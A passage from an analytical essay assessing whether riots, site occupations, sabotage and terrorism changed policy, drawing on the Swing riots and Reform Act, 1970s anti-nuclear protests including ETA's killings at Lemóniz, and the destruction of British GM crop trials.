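They checked in several ways whether hidden differences between riotous and quiet places could explain the result. By one estimate, such differences would have to matter about two and a half times as much as everything they had measured to account for the whole effect. They also repeated the calculation for the election of summer 1830, before the riots had spread. Later riots could not have affected that vote, so a link between the two would have pointed to a hidden difference. They found no significant link. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no significant difference either, which suggests that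 voters reacted to what they had seen themselves.

Aidt and Franck also used an instrument, which was travel time on foot from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the first disturbances broke out. The riots spread outwards along the roads, so distant constituencies had fewer of them. With this method the effect is about five times as large, at 2.5 percentage points per riot. But distance from Sevenoaks is a less convincing instrument than soil, because it may also reflect other things that set south-east England apart. When they controlled for latitude and longitude, the instrument became weak, though they still found an effect using a test designed for weak instruments.

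Their boldest conclusion, that the Whigs would not have won a majority without the riots, depends on the size of the effect. Subtracting 5.2 points from 56.6 still leaves the reformers with an average of just over 51 per cent in England, so the riots decided the election only if the larger estimates are right.

Aidt and Franck's explanation is that voters feared radical politicians would join forces with the labourers, and hoped a limited reform would satisfy the middle-class dissidents who might lead a revolution. France had just had a revolution, in July 1830. Many voters were tenant farmers or lived in small market towns, and had seen the violence at close range. Another possibility is that voters were rewarding the Whigs for suppressing the riots. The evidence is mixed, since Whigs did better in counties with harsher sentences but worse in those that had a special commission. Allowing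 for sentences and special commissions barely changed the estimated effect of the riots.

### The one-vote majority of March 1831

Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the earlier Commons vote, which the bill survived by 302 to 301. They compared fear of revolution, the pressure of public opinion, and self-interest as possible motives among the 466 English members who voted. They measured the first two using a catalogue of 2,726 protests between January 1828 and the day of the vote, and the petitions each constituency had sent to Parliament.

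Aidt and Franck found that the rural violence of the Swing riots had no detectable effect on how members voted. Violence in towns had an effect when they tested it alone, but the effect was no longer significant once they also accounted for petitions and peaceful meetings for reform. The petitions and meetings still mattered. So did self-interest, since members for county seats, which stood to gain from the bill, were 27 percentage points more likely to support it than other members. The majority was only one vote, so any of these influences could have decided the result.

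The two studies are compatible. Most members did not live in their constituencies and many spent the winter in London, whereas voters lived near the burning haystacks. The second study also counted protesters across a whole county, so it could miss an effect confined to a few miles around a riot.

In November 1830, days after becoming Prime Minister, Grey told the Lords that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In a December poster reproduced in The National Archives' *What caused the Swing riots in the 1830s*, one labourer tells another that Grey's promised change would stop the "burning and mobbing". But the Whig leaders had favoured reform long before the riots, and Grey had good reason to use an argument that might frighten reluctant peers. Aidt and Franck accept that the riots do not explain why the reform began. They believe Parliament would have reformed itself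 eventually, though not in 1832.

Neither study measures any effect on rules about machinery. The labourers had attacked threshing machines and asked for higher wages, and few had clear demands about Parliament. The Reform Act gave the vote to better-off men but not to the labourers. Even if the riots helped to change the constitution, that is weak evidence that sabotage can win restrictions on the technology under attack.

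### Machines, wages and poor relief

The labourers' main gain against threshing machines was their withdrawal. Many farmers put them away to placate the labourers, some on their landlords' orders. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale, and judged the labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. Caprettini and Voth's count of machines stops in July 1830, so it cannot show how many farmers gave them up or for how long. Machine threshing did become widespread later in the century.

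A farmer lost little by giving up a threshing machine. Labour was cheap, and if the machine put his labourers out of work, he had to help support them through the poor rate. If he refused to give it up, he could lose a barn. Luders's cost model predicts that a target will give way under these conditions. Cheap labour is also a confounder, because it gave farmers a reason to do without machines even when nobody was threatening them. Caprettini and Voth cite an Oxfordshire farmer of about 1850 who had so many men to employ that he had his land dug with spades instead of ploughed.

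Wage gains were less secure. Farmers in many places agreed to pay more, and some landlords and clergymen lowered rents and tithes, the share of the harvest owed to the Church. Many farmers then broke their promises. In 1833 labourers at Tolpuddle in Dorset, one of the counties where the special commission had sat, were organising against wage cuts that had reduced them almost to starvation. The next year a court sentenced six of them to transportation for swearing a secret oath.

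Poor relief became harsher. Parishes had often topped up low wages with cash, but the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 aimed to end these payments and make people who needed help enter a workhouse, where conditions were deliberately unpleasant. Rioters in 1830 had attacked workhouses and the officials who ran poor relief. In 1845 an inquiry began into the workhouse at Andover in Hampshire, one of the main riot counties, after reports that hungry inmates were eating the marrow from bones they had to crush for fertiliser.

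The riots probably helped put poor relief on the political agenda. The royal commission that prepared the new law asked about their causes. According to a count cited by Aidt and Franck, it attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops. But ratepayers had complained about the cost of relief for years, and both Whigs and Tories already wanted to change the system. A Poor Law of this kind would therefore probably have passed without the riots, and perhaps even without the Reform Act, though the riots may have led Parliament to act sooner.

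## Occupations and armed attacks at nuclear sites, 1975 to 1984

In the early 1970s governments in western Europe and North America planned hundreds of nuclear reactors, and several enlarged their plans after the 1973 oil crisis. Opponents tried petitions and lawsuits, then began to occupy building sites. Some fought the police, and in Spain the Basque separatist group ETA killed workers and engineers. These conflicts are a better test of tactics than the conflicts over machine-breaking, because the opponents all faced much the same technology in the same decade.

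Other strong influences also make it hard to isolate the effect of these occupations and attacks. Electricity demand grew more slowly than planners had forecast, and reactors became far more expensive. Accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979) and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) frightened the public. Companies would have cancelled some reactors even if nobody had protested.

### Wyhl

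Wyhl, a village in the wine-growing south-west of Germany, had about 3,000 residents in 1975. The nuclear station planned there was to have four 1,300-megawatt reactors and would have been the largest in the world, according to *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl* (Mossmann, 1975). Opponents started with legal means. They collected nearly 100,000 signatures, and five municipalities and a dozen individuals went to court (the journal Interrogations, 1978).

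Under West German law, a lawsuit against a building permit normally stopped the work. The licensing authority could override this with an "immediate effect order", which declared that construction was urgent and in the public interest. It issued one for Wyhl on the grounds that delay would endanger the electricity supply.

On the morning of 18 February 1975, some 300 local people walked onto the site, and within an hour every machine had stopped. Most were middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Police cleared the site, but a few days later several thousand people retook it and held it for most of the year. In March the administrative court in Freiburg withdrew the immediate-effect order because it was not convinced that a pause would cause a shortage. These details come from Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a comparison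 of 18 countries.

The occupation ended in an informal agreement between the protesters, the contractor and the state government. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, officials promised that work would not restart before a final court decision. In March 1977 the court banned construction because of shortcomings in the design. A higher court lifted the ban in 1982, but the company never built the plant.

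Until the court ruled in March 1975, the company was legally free to build, and only the people occupying the site stopped it. The occupation kept the project at an early stage, when abandoning it was still cheap. It also got the state government to negotiate, which the signatures had not done. It did not cause the lawsuits, which came first, and the judges gave technical reasons for their decisions.

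### Kaiseraugst

Six weeks after the farmers walked onto the site at Wyhl, opponents of a planned plant at Kaiseraugst, near Basel, occupied its building site. The occupation lasted eleven weeks from 1 April 1975, according to The Swiss Times' *Chronology of the Swiss nuclear debate* (2024). The organisers insisted on non-violence. Photographs in the Swiss National Museum's *Opposition to Kaiseraugst nuclear power plant* (2024) show activists tidying the camp, and the occupiers left the site as they had found it.

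The authorities did not give up the project for another thirteen years. In 1979 Swiss voters narrowly rejected an initiative to tighten control over building nuclear plants, and in 1984 they rejected another that would have ruled out new ones. Between the votes, opponents demonstrated against granting Kaiseraugst planning permission. On 9 November 1988 the government asked parliament to approve an agreement with the company to abandon the plant, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Message à l'appui de l'arrêté fédéral relatif à une convention réglant l'abandon* (1988) records. The company was to receive compensation.

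The Chernobyl accident probably explains why the project ended in 1988. Année Politique Suisse's *Kernenergie in der Schweiz nach Tschernobyl bis 2000* connects the accident with a loss of confidence in nuclear power and with two new popular initiatives in 1987, one for a moratorium and one for a complete exit. But Chernobyl cannot explain why the plant was still unbuilt in 1986, eleven years after the occupation, or why talks about giving it up had already failed before the accident.

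Two other Swiss plants, Gösgen and Leibstadt, opened in 1979 and 1984 despite weak demand and public unease. Both were already under construction when the occupation of Kaiseraugst began. Occupations seem to do the most damage to projects where construction has barely begun.

### Seabrook

Opponents of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire challenged it in licensing hearings almost from the time a utility proposed it in 1969. According to the Clamshell Alliance's own account, *Taking Direct Action*, they lost faith in a process in which federal regulators had never refused a permit. The town voted against the plant in 1976, but the company and the state went ahead.

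Opponents then formed the Clamshell Alliance, which organised its occupations as civil disobedience. Each participant had to train in non-violence and join an "affinity group" of six to twenty people, according to Narco News. In May 1977 The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook* listed farmers, schoolteachers, doctors, housewives, students and blue-collar workers among its supporters. Police arrested 18 people at the first occupation in August 1976 and 180 at the second. On 30 April 1977 more than 2,000 people entered the site and stayed for nearly a day. Police arrested 1,414 of them, and the authorities held some in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks.

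The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal licensing body, had halted construction before the occupation, as HISTORY.com's *This Day In History* notes, so the occupation could not have stopped it. Work later resumed, and one of the two planned reactors began commercial operation in 1990, late and far over budget. EBSCO's *Antinuclear movement of the 1970s* credits the Clamshell Alliance with part of the delay and the extra cost.

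Tom Wellock, the regulator's historian, said in The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017) that Seabrook had made nuclear power a national issue. He considered the movement a significant reason that a plan to build as many as 1,000 American reactors failed. Ed Brown, who had run the plant, also acknowledged in WCVB's *25 years later, Seabrook remains pivotal in nuclear debate* (2015) that the protests had affected the industry.

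Observers at the time were less sure. Daniel Ford, director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, said in Time's *The Siege of Seabrook* that the protesters had impressed him. But he compared their action to "beating a dead horse", because the industry had already come to a halt. Irwin Bupp of Harvard Business School said a moratorium on new plants already existed in practice. Ford had reason to praise the occupation, which makes his doubt more persuasive than Wellock's judgment forty years later. By his account, the American slump was under way two years before Three Mile Island.

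Some activists then wanted more confrontation. In May 1980 about 1,500 people tried to force their way onto the site, but National Guardsmen and police from five states drove them back, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Hampshire thwarts occupation of nuclear site*. In another report, the newspaper called the attempt a "costly weekend of futility", and other anti-nuclear groups said they preferred public education. In *Nukes' Achilles Heel*, the Clamshell Alliance gives much of the credit to a campaign in which activists ended the practice of charging electricity customers for Seabrook while it was still under construction. This restricted how reactors were financed, not how they operated, and it hurt a company already struggling to pay for the plant.

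### Brokdorf and Creys-Malville

The main German parties kept nuclear power out of the federal election campaign of autumn 1976. Soon afterwards the authorities issued a construction permit for a plant at Brokdorf, on the lower Elbe in northern Germany. They announced it only after the company had brought in its equipment overnight and police had sealed off the site. Two weeks later 10,000 people demonstrated. Large groups broke through the barriers and fought the police, who stopped them from occupying the site permanently.

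Kolb argues that the violence at Brokdorf helped the movement. It put nuclear power at the top of the news, and state branches of the two parties in the federal government, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, adopted anti-nuclear positions. In 1977 courts suspended construction at Brokdorf and three other plants. The Brokdorf judges asked how they could find a public interest in building immediately when politicians disagreed about it. Their question is the best evidence for Kolb's argument because it shows that political disagreement affected a legal decision.

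In December 1977 the federal government revised its energy programme to aim for as much nuclear power as necessary, rather than as much as possible. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. Later they formally required a workable plan for nuclear waste before licensing a plant.

It is hard to say how much of this the violence caused. Kolb counts an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act that required every precaution known to science among the effects of disruption. Parliament passed it in August 1976, before the fighting at Brokdorf, so only the peaceful occupation at Wyhl could have contributed to it. Even that is uncertain, because Germany's highest administrative court had already ruled in 1972 that safety came before the promotion of nuclear power. The later changes came after the fighting at Brokdorf, which did not stop the plant from opening in 1986,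 but they also came after several years of lawsuits and peaceful demonstrations.

Creys-Malville, in south-eastern France, was the site of a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses. About 20,000 people took part in a largely successful demonstration there in July 1976. A year later between 40,000 and 60,000 came, and one demonstrator died in a battle with the police. The French anti-nuclear movement lost much of its credibility and mass following, while a radical fringe turned to more violent tactics. The government did not change its policy, and the reactor started up in the mid-1980s.

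Two violent clashes within nine months had very different results. In Germany, nuclear power split the governing parties, and the new Greens threatened to take their votes. In France, no large party or court was ready to take up the movement's demands after Creys-Malville. The Socialists were divided too, but French parties argued mostly about who should own the industry and profit from it. French opponents also had less to gain in court because France had no atomic energy law, so they could challenge little more than procedural irregularities. Between 1975 and 1981 they brought cases against more than fourteen planned plants, and the courts dismissed or rejected nearly all of the cases.

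The French movement did win at Plogoff in Brittany, where resistance was persistent and had deep local roots. The Socialist government cancelled the planned reactors in June 1981, weeks after François Mitterrand won the presidency. According to Kolb, the government cut the national programme only slightly, and did so because it expected to have more capacity than it needed.

### Lemóniz

ETA's campaign against the Lemóniz plant, on the coast near Bilbao, is the strongest evidence that violence can precede a halt. The utility Iberduero began the project in 1972, under the Franco dictatorship. *La central nuclear de Lemoiz y la formación del ecologismo vasco (1972-1987)* (Serra Riera, 2026) explains that the company planned four nuclear stations in the Basque Country and Navarre, with eleven reactors. The local building licence was provisional, and Iberduero did not meet its conditions. The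 company did not submit construction plans until 1976, and those were an incomplete copy of the plans for an American plant. There was no evacuation plan until 1981.

Peaceful opposition helped stop another of the four projects, at Deba, which was in the same region and belonged to the same company. Residents set up a committee in 1973, collected signatures and held lectures. The sculptor Eduardo Chillida designed a protest sticker, and campaigners printed 200,000 copies. The town council opposed the plant in 1974, and the provincial government did the same in 1976 after commissioning a technical report. Iberduero withdrew the project. However, it had not started building at Deba, whereas construction at Lemóniz was well under way.

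Opposition to Lemóniz grew quickly after that success. In June 1976 a new committee, backed by 41 associations and at least 50,000 people, complained to the provincial government about legal and technical faults in the project. It argued that the Basque coast was too crowded for nuclear power and that Bilbao was only 12 kilometres from the reactors, but it did not object to nuclear power in general. In August between 30,000 and 60,000 people marched at Plentzia. On 14 July 1977 between 150,000 and 200,000 marched in Bilbao, where some chanted for a popular vote on the plant and others for ETA. Construction continued. The provincial government had voted that spring to change its land-use plan to make the works legal.

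ETA began attacking Iberduero and the Lemoniz nuclear plant in 1977, according to Arovite's *Timeline of terrorism in the Basque Country (1968-2011)*. On 17 March 1978 a bomb at the plant killed two workers, Andrés Guerra and Alberto Negro. A second bomb killed another worker in 1979. ETA's involvement divided the anti-nuclear movement, according to Eusko Ikaskuntza's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*, an entry in a Basque encyclopedia. Some supporters gradually dropped out, while others openly favoured armed struggle.

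On 29 January 1981 ETA kidnapped the plant's chief engineer, José María Ryan, and gave Iberduero a week to begin demolition. A large crowd marched through Bilbao to demand his release. ETA killed him on 6 February. The murder set off the first general strike against ETA, and *An Eye for an Eye* (Armstrong, 2015) reports that 200,000 people gathered three days later. But Iberduero also suspended work at the plant.

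The Basque regional government, which supported the project, then agreed to manage it through new public companies. On 5 May 1982, the day their boards first met, ETA murdered Ryan's successor, Ángel Pascual. A spokesman for the Basque government insisted that the project could not and would not be stopped, but the workforce scattered. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* described the plant as practically finished, at a cost of $1.5 billion. In September the central government took control of the project by decree.

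The Socialists won the national election the following month. Their energy plan, which parliament published and debated in 1984, stopped work on five reactors: two at Lemóniz, two at Valdecaballeros in western Spain and one at Trillo in the centre. ETA had no campaign at Valdecaballeros or Trillo, so at least three of the five stoppages need a national explanation, and there are several. The big utilities had borrowed too heavily since 1970, and the old programme of 22,000 megawatts was far larger than the country could afford. The Socialists had become strongly anti-nuclear after Three Mile Island, and opponents of new plants outnumbered supporters by almost 20 percentage points.

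The dates also suggest that ETA did not cause the moratorium as a whole. In its 1982 energy plan, more than a year after Ryan's death, the previous government acknowledged that plants were behind schedule but kept its commitment to nuclear power. Policy changed only when the Socialists took office.

The case that violence had an effect is much stronger for Lemóniz itself. Five years of petitions and some of the largest anti-nuclear marches in the world had failed to stop construction, but work stopped after Ryan's murder. The government allowed builders to finish other reactors whose construction was well advanced, such as those at Cofrentes and Ascó. Without the killings, Lemóniz would probably have been finished too, and might have been operating before the Socialists drew up their list. ETA therefore forced a withdrawal that the national moratorium later made official. The moratorium may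 also have suited ministers, because it let them give up Lemóniz as one of several unaffordable plants without appearing to surrender to ETA.

Kolb treats Lemóniz as an exception and quotes the political scientist Wolfgang Rüdig, who thought it became a major issue only because radical nationalists exploited it as a symbol. Serra Riera's account makes that hard to accept for the early years, when the committee's objections concerned safety, land use and legality. But Lemóniz was unusual in ways that limit what other movements could learn from it. ETA could stop work because employees believed it would go on killing them, and it had an armed organisation and a hard core of supporters who saw Lemóniz as part of a larger war. ETA killed five people at or because of the plant, and much of the peaceful movement broke up.

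The government let investors recover the money they had put into the abandoned reactors through a surcharge on electricity bills, which lasted until 2015 according to the American Nuclear Society's *Spain's Nuclear History*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 1996 the utilities raised 715 billion pesetas, about 4.3 billion dollars, by selling their rights to this compensation. In terms of Luders's cost model, the surcharge made it much cheaper for the companies to give in.

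### Kitschelt's comparison

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt offered the best-known explanation of why similar protests had such different results. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compared how easily outsiders could bring their demands into the political systems of the United States, West Germany, Sweden and France, and how well each state could carry out its policies. Kitschelt expected opponents to work through parties, hearings and petitions where access was easy, and to turn to confrontation where it was difficult. If the state was also bad at carrying out its policies, opponents could obstruct a programme even when they could not change the government's mind.

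His figures for construction delays fit the second part of this argument. They cover plants that should have been finished between 1976 and 1980.

| Country | Access for outsiders | Ability to carry out policy | Average delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open | Weak | 86 months |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 56 months |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 26 months |
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 months |

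Delays were long in the United States and West Germany, where implementation was weak, although German protest was much more violent. They were short in France and Sweden, where implementation was strong, although the French fought at Creys-Malville and the Swedes held a referendum. On these figures, institutions made more difference than tactics. But Kitschelt had only one country for each combination, so anything else that set France apart from the United States could also explain the difference in delays. Utilities also sometimes slowed construction for their own reasons, such as no longer needing the electricity so soon.

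Rucht's *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* compared the movements in the United States, France and West Germany and found the idea of an opportunity structure too simple. Kolb tested the idea on 18 countries. For each country, he counted the reactors that were planned but never completed, or that were closed before Chernobyl for reasons other than technical or economic failure, and divided that count by the number originally planned. A score of 100 per cent means the whole programme was abandoned.

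Across all 18 countries, the openness of institutions was not significantly related to this score. The strongest predictor was conflict over nuclear power between and within political parties, followed by public opinion. The strength of the protest movement made no significant difference by itself. France's movement was one of the strongest and achieved almost nothing, while the Dutch movement, which was only moderately strong, stopped the plans for three new plants.

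Kolb did find that openness mattered after excluding Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had not yet introduced nuclear power when opposition began. Governments there had spent little and could drop their plans cheaply. The Danish prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, did so in 1976 after opinion polls showed strong opposition. In countries that already had reactors, opponents usually had to obstruct the programme plant by plant, and they needed courts, regional governments or referendums to do it.

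Movements in these four countries won completely without occupying a site, but Kolb thinks they did not need to, because politicians were already listening. Opponents turned to occupations mainly where politicians were not listening, so a simple count of victories would make occupations look less effective than they were.

Kolb's measure counts a planned reactor that a company cancelled for lack of demand the same as one that protesters blocked, so it probably exaggerates what the movements achieved. The movements' success may also have produced some of the conditions that seem to explain it. Koopmans and Duyvendak found in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* that public opinion turned against nuclear power partly because movements had managed to block or slow it. In the United States, Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that anti-nuclear protest increased after companies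 cancelled reactors, so some of the link between protest and cancellation exists because cancellations led to protest.

### Accidents, falling demand and rising costs

The accident at Three Mile Island happened too late to explain the halt at Wyhl, the Danish decision or the start of the German licensing gap. It also happened after Austrian voters rejected a completed plant at Zwentendorf in November 1978, by 50.47 to 49.53 per cent. It is a serious rival explanation only for later decisions, such as the Spanish moratorium.

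The Chernobyl accident alarmed several countries at once, which gave researchers something close to a natural experiment. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests reported in national newspapers in West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Protests rose sharply only in West Germany, where 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned nuclear reprocessing plant less than a month before the accident. Protest did not increase at all in the Netherlands. Yet the Dutch government, with an election approaching, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, showing that an accident could stop a programme for a time with almost no street protest.

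Slower growth in demand weakened the case for new reactors everywhere, but countries responded differently. France continued to build through the 1970s. One possible reason is that it imported 75 per cent of its energy, compared with 58 per cent in West Germany, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. Kolb, however, found no relationship between dependence on imported energy and the share of its nuclear programme that a country gave up.

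Cost is the hardest factor to separate from protest, because protest could raise it. Some scholars hold that American utilities abandoned reactors mainly for economic reasons. Kolb replies that part of the expense had political causes. He cites a 1981 German estimate that nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, but would have cost 6.1 without the delays caused by court orders and changes in safety requirements. He also cites Charles Komanoff's finding that stricter standards in the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work.

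Those figures are upper limits on what opponents achieved. Regulators would have tightened some rules anyway, and Kitschelt noted that spending on safety research also led to new requirements and further delays. Most of the delay opponents did cause probably came from litigation, since lawsuits continued for years after the occupations ended. Opponents rarely won in the end, and Kitschelt found no case by 1986 in which an American or West German appeals court had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. German officials nevertheless spent much longer on each permit, because they tried to answer in advance every objection a judge might accept.

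Delay was most damaging when forecasts of demand were falling. A German or American utility that waited five years for a reactor could find by then that it no longer needed the next one. French plants opened little more than a year late, so by the time the government expected a surplus in 1981, it had already built or begun most of its programme.

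## The destruction of GM crop trials in Britain since 1997

In the late 1990s British activists began destroying field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops, which were authorised outdoor plantings for research or safety testing. Companies had to test a crop in British conditions before they could sell it to farmers there. In *Victory!*, the campaigner Jim Thomas recalls that at the end of 1996 widespread planting of GM oilseed rape seemed barely a year away. By April 2004 farmers had still not planted any GM crop commercially, and the German company Bayer had just abandoned the only variety that the government was ready to license. Thomas gives much of the credit to the people who pulled up crops, but supermarkets, shoppers and the government's own experiment on how GM crops affected wildlife deserve at least as much.

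### Night raids and open protest

The first saboteurs came mostly from small local groups that had spent the previous six years fighting road-building. They damaged small trials at agricultural institutes in 1996 and 1997 and got hardly any coverage outside activist newsletters (Doherty and Hayes 2012, *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities*). The press took more interest in spring 1998, when activists destroyed a field of GM sugar beet in Norfolk at night and a two-week protest camp opened on the site four days later.

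Most raiders came at night and tried to leave unseen, but a group called genetiX snowball preferred something closer to civil disobedience. On 4 July 1998 six of its members openly attacked a trial belonging to the American company Monsanto, hoping to challenge government policy in court. About 1,000 people pledged to take similar action, but very few did, and injunctions hampered those who had started. The night raiders ran little risk, since courts in England and Wales convicted crop-destroyers in only two cases, both for open actions, and imposed small fines.

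### The farm-scale trials

The GM crops closest to market were herbicide-tolerant, meaning they survived a weedkiller that killed almost every other plant in the field. In 1998 English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, warned that growing them could harm farmland wildlife, which depends on weeds for food. Ministers agreed to test the crops on working farms, in trials called the Farm-Scale Evaluations.

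The industry had already agreed to a voluntary pause on commercial planting until spring 2000, according to The Independent. In November 1999 the companies accepted a longer pause, with no widespread planting until the evaluations were complete (Hansard, 2001). Brown (1999), in The Guardian, called the delay a victory for English Nature and the environment lobby.

This was in effect a moratorium. Sabotage came before it and could have influenced it. But English Nature's concern was about weedkillers and wildlife, and would have been just as serious without the sabotage. Shoppers were also turning against GM food after "mad cow disease" had damaged their trust in food regulators. In March 1999 Marks & Spencer became the first British supermarket to ban GM ingredients, and Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco followed, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*. Public distrust could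 explain both the sabotage and the government's caution.

Researchers split each field, growing the GM crop on one half and a conventional variety, under its usual weedkillers, on the other. They then compared the weeds, seeds, insects and snails in the two halves. Farms vary so much that a handful of fields would not have given reliable results. Squire, in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, explains that his team planned for 60 to 75 sites per crop, and Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003), in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations*, calculated that about 60 would support valid conclusions. The steering committee allowed for spare sites. A government spokesperson said in edie's *GM committee publishes rules for next year's UK trials* that this was partly because people were "going around trashing sites" and partly because seeds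 sometimes fail to germinate.

An experiment of this kind can lose several fields without much harm. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of fields, so a trial that starts with 66 fields and loses six has only about 5 per cent more uncertainty. Losing a field also removes both of its halves, so the loss does not favour either crop.

### How much did the activists destroy?

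The counts differ widely. Doherty and Hayes, relying on a 2001 account by J. Thomas, give 40 small trial sites damaged by the end of 1998 and another 70 in 1999. For the farm-scale trials, they repeat an activist newsletter's claim that activists destroyed or damaged 91 of 476. The total of 476 does not match the official record in Hansard (2004), where a minister told Parliament that the trials had used 273 plantings on 264 sites.

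Sense About Science, a trust that defends scientific evidence in public debate, counted 52 incidents against the farm-scale trials between January 1999 and April 2003, and 28 against basic plant research. Times Higher Education published these counts as preliminary findings. They are hard to compare with the activists' figure because a single field could have several incidents, and research institutes had their own reasons to report every incident.

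A trial reported as damaged may also have suffered very little harm. In July 2000, urban75's *Genetic trials trashed!* (2000) carried activists' claims that they had damaged or destroyed nine of 48 farm-scale trials in three weeks and that the programme's credibility was "in tatters", but it described the nine sites as partially destroyed. A better measure is how many fields the researchers had to abandon. They gave up two of the 74 fields sown in spring 2002 because of damage by protesters, according to Hansard (2002).

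Squire, who worked on the evaluations, writes that the damage led to the loss of "very little" data. At the few sites that activists hit repeatedly, the team carried on measuring, and many came to regard the raids as something like bad weather. The farmers had a harder time, and some suffered attacks on themselves or their property. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks* reports that the final data covered 187 spring-sown fields (66 of beet, 55 of maize and 66 of oilseed rape). Maize fell slightly short of the planned 60.

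### Lyng and the acquittals

In the best-known attack, 28 Greenpeace activists openly cut down part of a GM maize crop on William Brigham's farm at Lyng in Norfolk on 26 July 1999. Lord Melchett, the executive director of Greenpeace UK, led them, and police arrested all 28. The crop was part of the third farm-scale experiment activists had disrupted in eight weeks, according to BioWorld, and only seven were under way that year.

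The first jury, in April 2000, cleared the defendants of theft but could not agree on criminal damage. In September a second jury acquitted them of criminal damage. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 lets people damage property to protect other property, and the defendants argued that pollen from the maize would have contaminated neighbouring crops. Brigham said that "the bullies have won", and The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal* reports that the verdict dismayed the government and the industry.

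The acquittals did not change the rules. Greenpeace demanded an end to the farm-scale trials, and the government refused the same day. A lawyer pointed out in Farmers Weekly's *GM acquittal sets no precedent* (2000) that a jury's verdict does not bind later courts. The verdict did not set off a lasting wave of attacks either, and Sense About Science found that they were declining by 2003. But the verdict did weaken the threat of prosecution. In October 2003 the Conservative peer Baroness Byford was still citing acquittals as proof that nothing could stop the saboteurs.

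The crop destruction at Lyng drew more public attention than any other in Britain, but Greenpeace UK did not repeat it. Doherty and Hayes report that some of Greenpeace's other national branches thought the action compromised their commitment to non-violence.

### What the experiment found and what ministers decided

The results appeared in October 2003. In beet and spring oilseed rape, the weedkiller used on the GM crop killed weeds that came up late and normally survived to set seed, which left less food for insects and other animals. In maize, the GM half of the field was better for wildlife because conventional farmers used atrazine and related weedkillers, which were so effective that almost any alternative left more weeds alive. The European Union was already phasing out atrazine, and critics thought this made the maize comparison worthless.

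Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, based her policy on these findings. According to Hansard (2004), she told the Commons on 9 March 2004 that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU under the weedkiller regime used in the trials. She agreed in principle to the maize, a cattle-feed variety called Chardon LL, provided farmers grew it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm wildlife. The companies would have to monitor weedkiller use and provide new evidence when the European licence expired in 2006. The GM industry, not the taxpayer, would have to fund any scheme to compensate neighbouring farmers.

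The clearest restriction on GM crops in Britain rested on an experiment that activists had tried to wreck. Lord Whitty, a junior environment minister, called it ironic that campaign groups embraced the trials as soon as some of the results seemed to support their case. If the saboteurs had ruined the beet and rape trials, ministers would have lost their main scientific reason for opposing those crops. They might have extended the pause instead, because a government-sponsored public debate in 2003 found little support for early commercial planting. But they would have had much less evidence to present to the rest of the EU, which decided jointly which GM crops farmers could grow.

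### Why Bayer gave up its maize

Three weeks after Beckett's statement, Bayer abandoned Chardon LL in Britain, although the government had been prepared to let the company go ahead, but only on conditions.

In a statement reported by Times Higher Education (2004), Bayer blamed the conditions, complaining that ministers had not settled the details and that another open-ended delay would make a five-year-old variety "economically unviable". The company had an obvious interest in blaming the government, but Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also thought Chardon LL was out of date, according to the Mail & Guardian, and the director of an industry lobby group said that new maize strains had a commercial life of about five years. The variety had spent most of those five years waiting for the farm-scale trials to finish, and this delay did much of the harm, as delays had with the reactors of the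 1970s.

The conditions may also have made the crop a poor buy for farmers. A comment article hostile to GM, the Mail & Guardian's *GM ban gives time to reflect* (2004), pointed out that American farmers sprayed this kind of maize with a mixture that included atrazine. British farmers would have had to do without atrazine, which might have left too many weeds alive. The article added that no insurer would cover GM crops, so the industry would have had to pay for contamination itself.

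Elliot Morley, the environment minister, replied to Bayer that the market should decide whether GM crops were viable, and that a government study had found only limited short-term benefits in growing them. Demand was weak. Supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients from their own food, and Greenpeace (2000) reported that the Iceland chain was also dropping meat and dairy products from animals that had eaten GM feed. But Thomas concedes in his victory article that British dairy cattle were still eating imported GM feed.

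Doherty and Hayes draw attention to the protests. In the months before the withdrawal, activists held more than 50 that specifically targeted Bayer, by an activist newsletter's count. These probably made an unpromising product less attractive, but they seem unlikely to have stopped a profitable one. In Luders's cost model, Bayer had little to lose by giving in. No internal Bayer document has settled the matter, but the age of the variety and the unsettled rules on compensation explain the timing better than the protests do.

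### Secret locations and the end of field trials

Sabotage had a clearer effect on Bayer's decision to stop its field trials in Britain in 2003, some months before it gave up the maize. The government published the location of every trial to within a square kilometre, and Bayer said that opponents had destroyed most of its trials as a result. According to GMWatch's *Top GM food company abandons British crop trials*, a reprint of a report in The Observer, the company thought it had almost secured a deal to disclose only the county of each trial. Bayer stopped its trials after Beckett's department refused.

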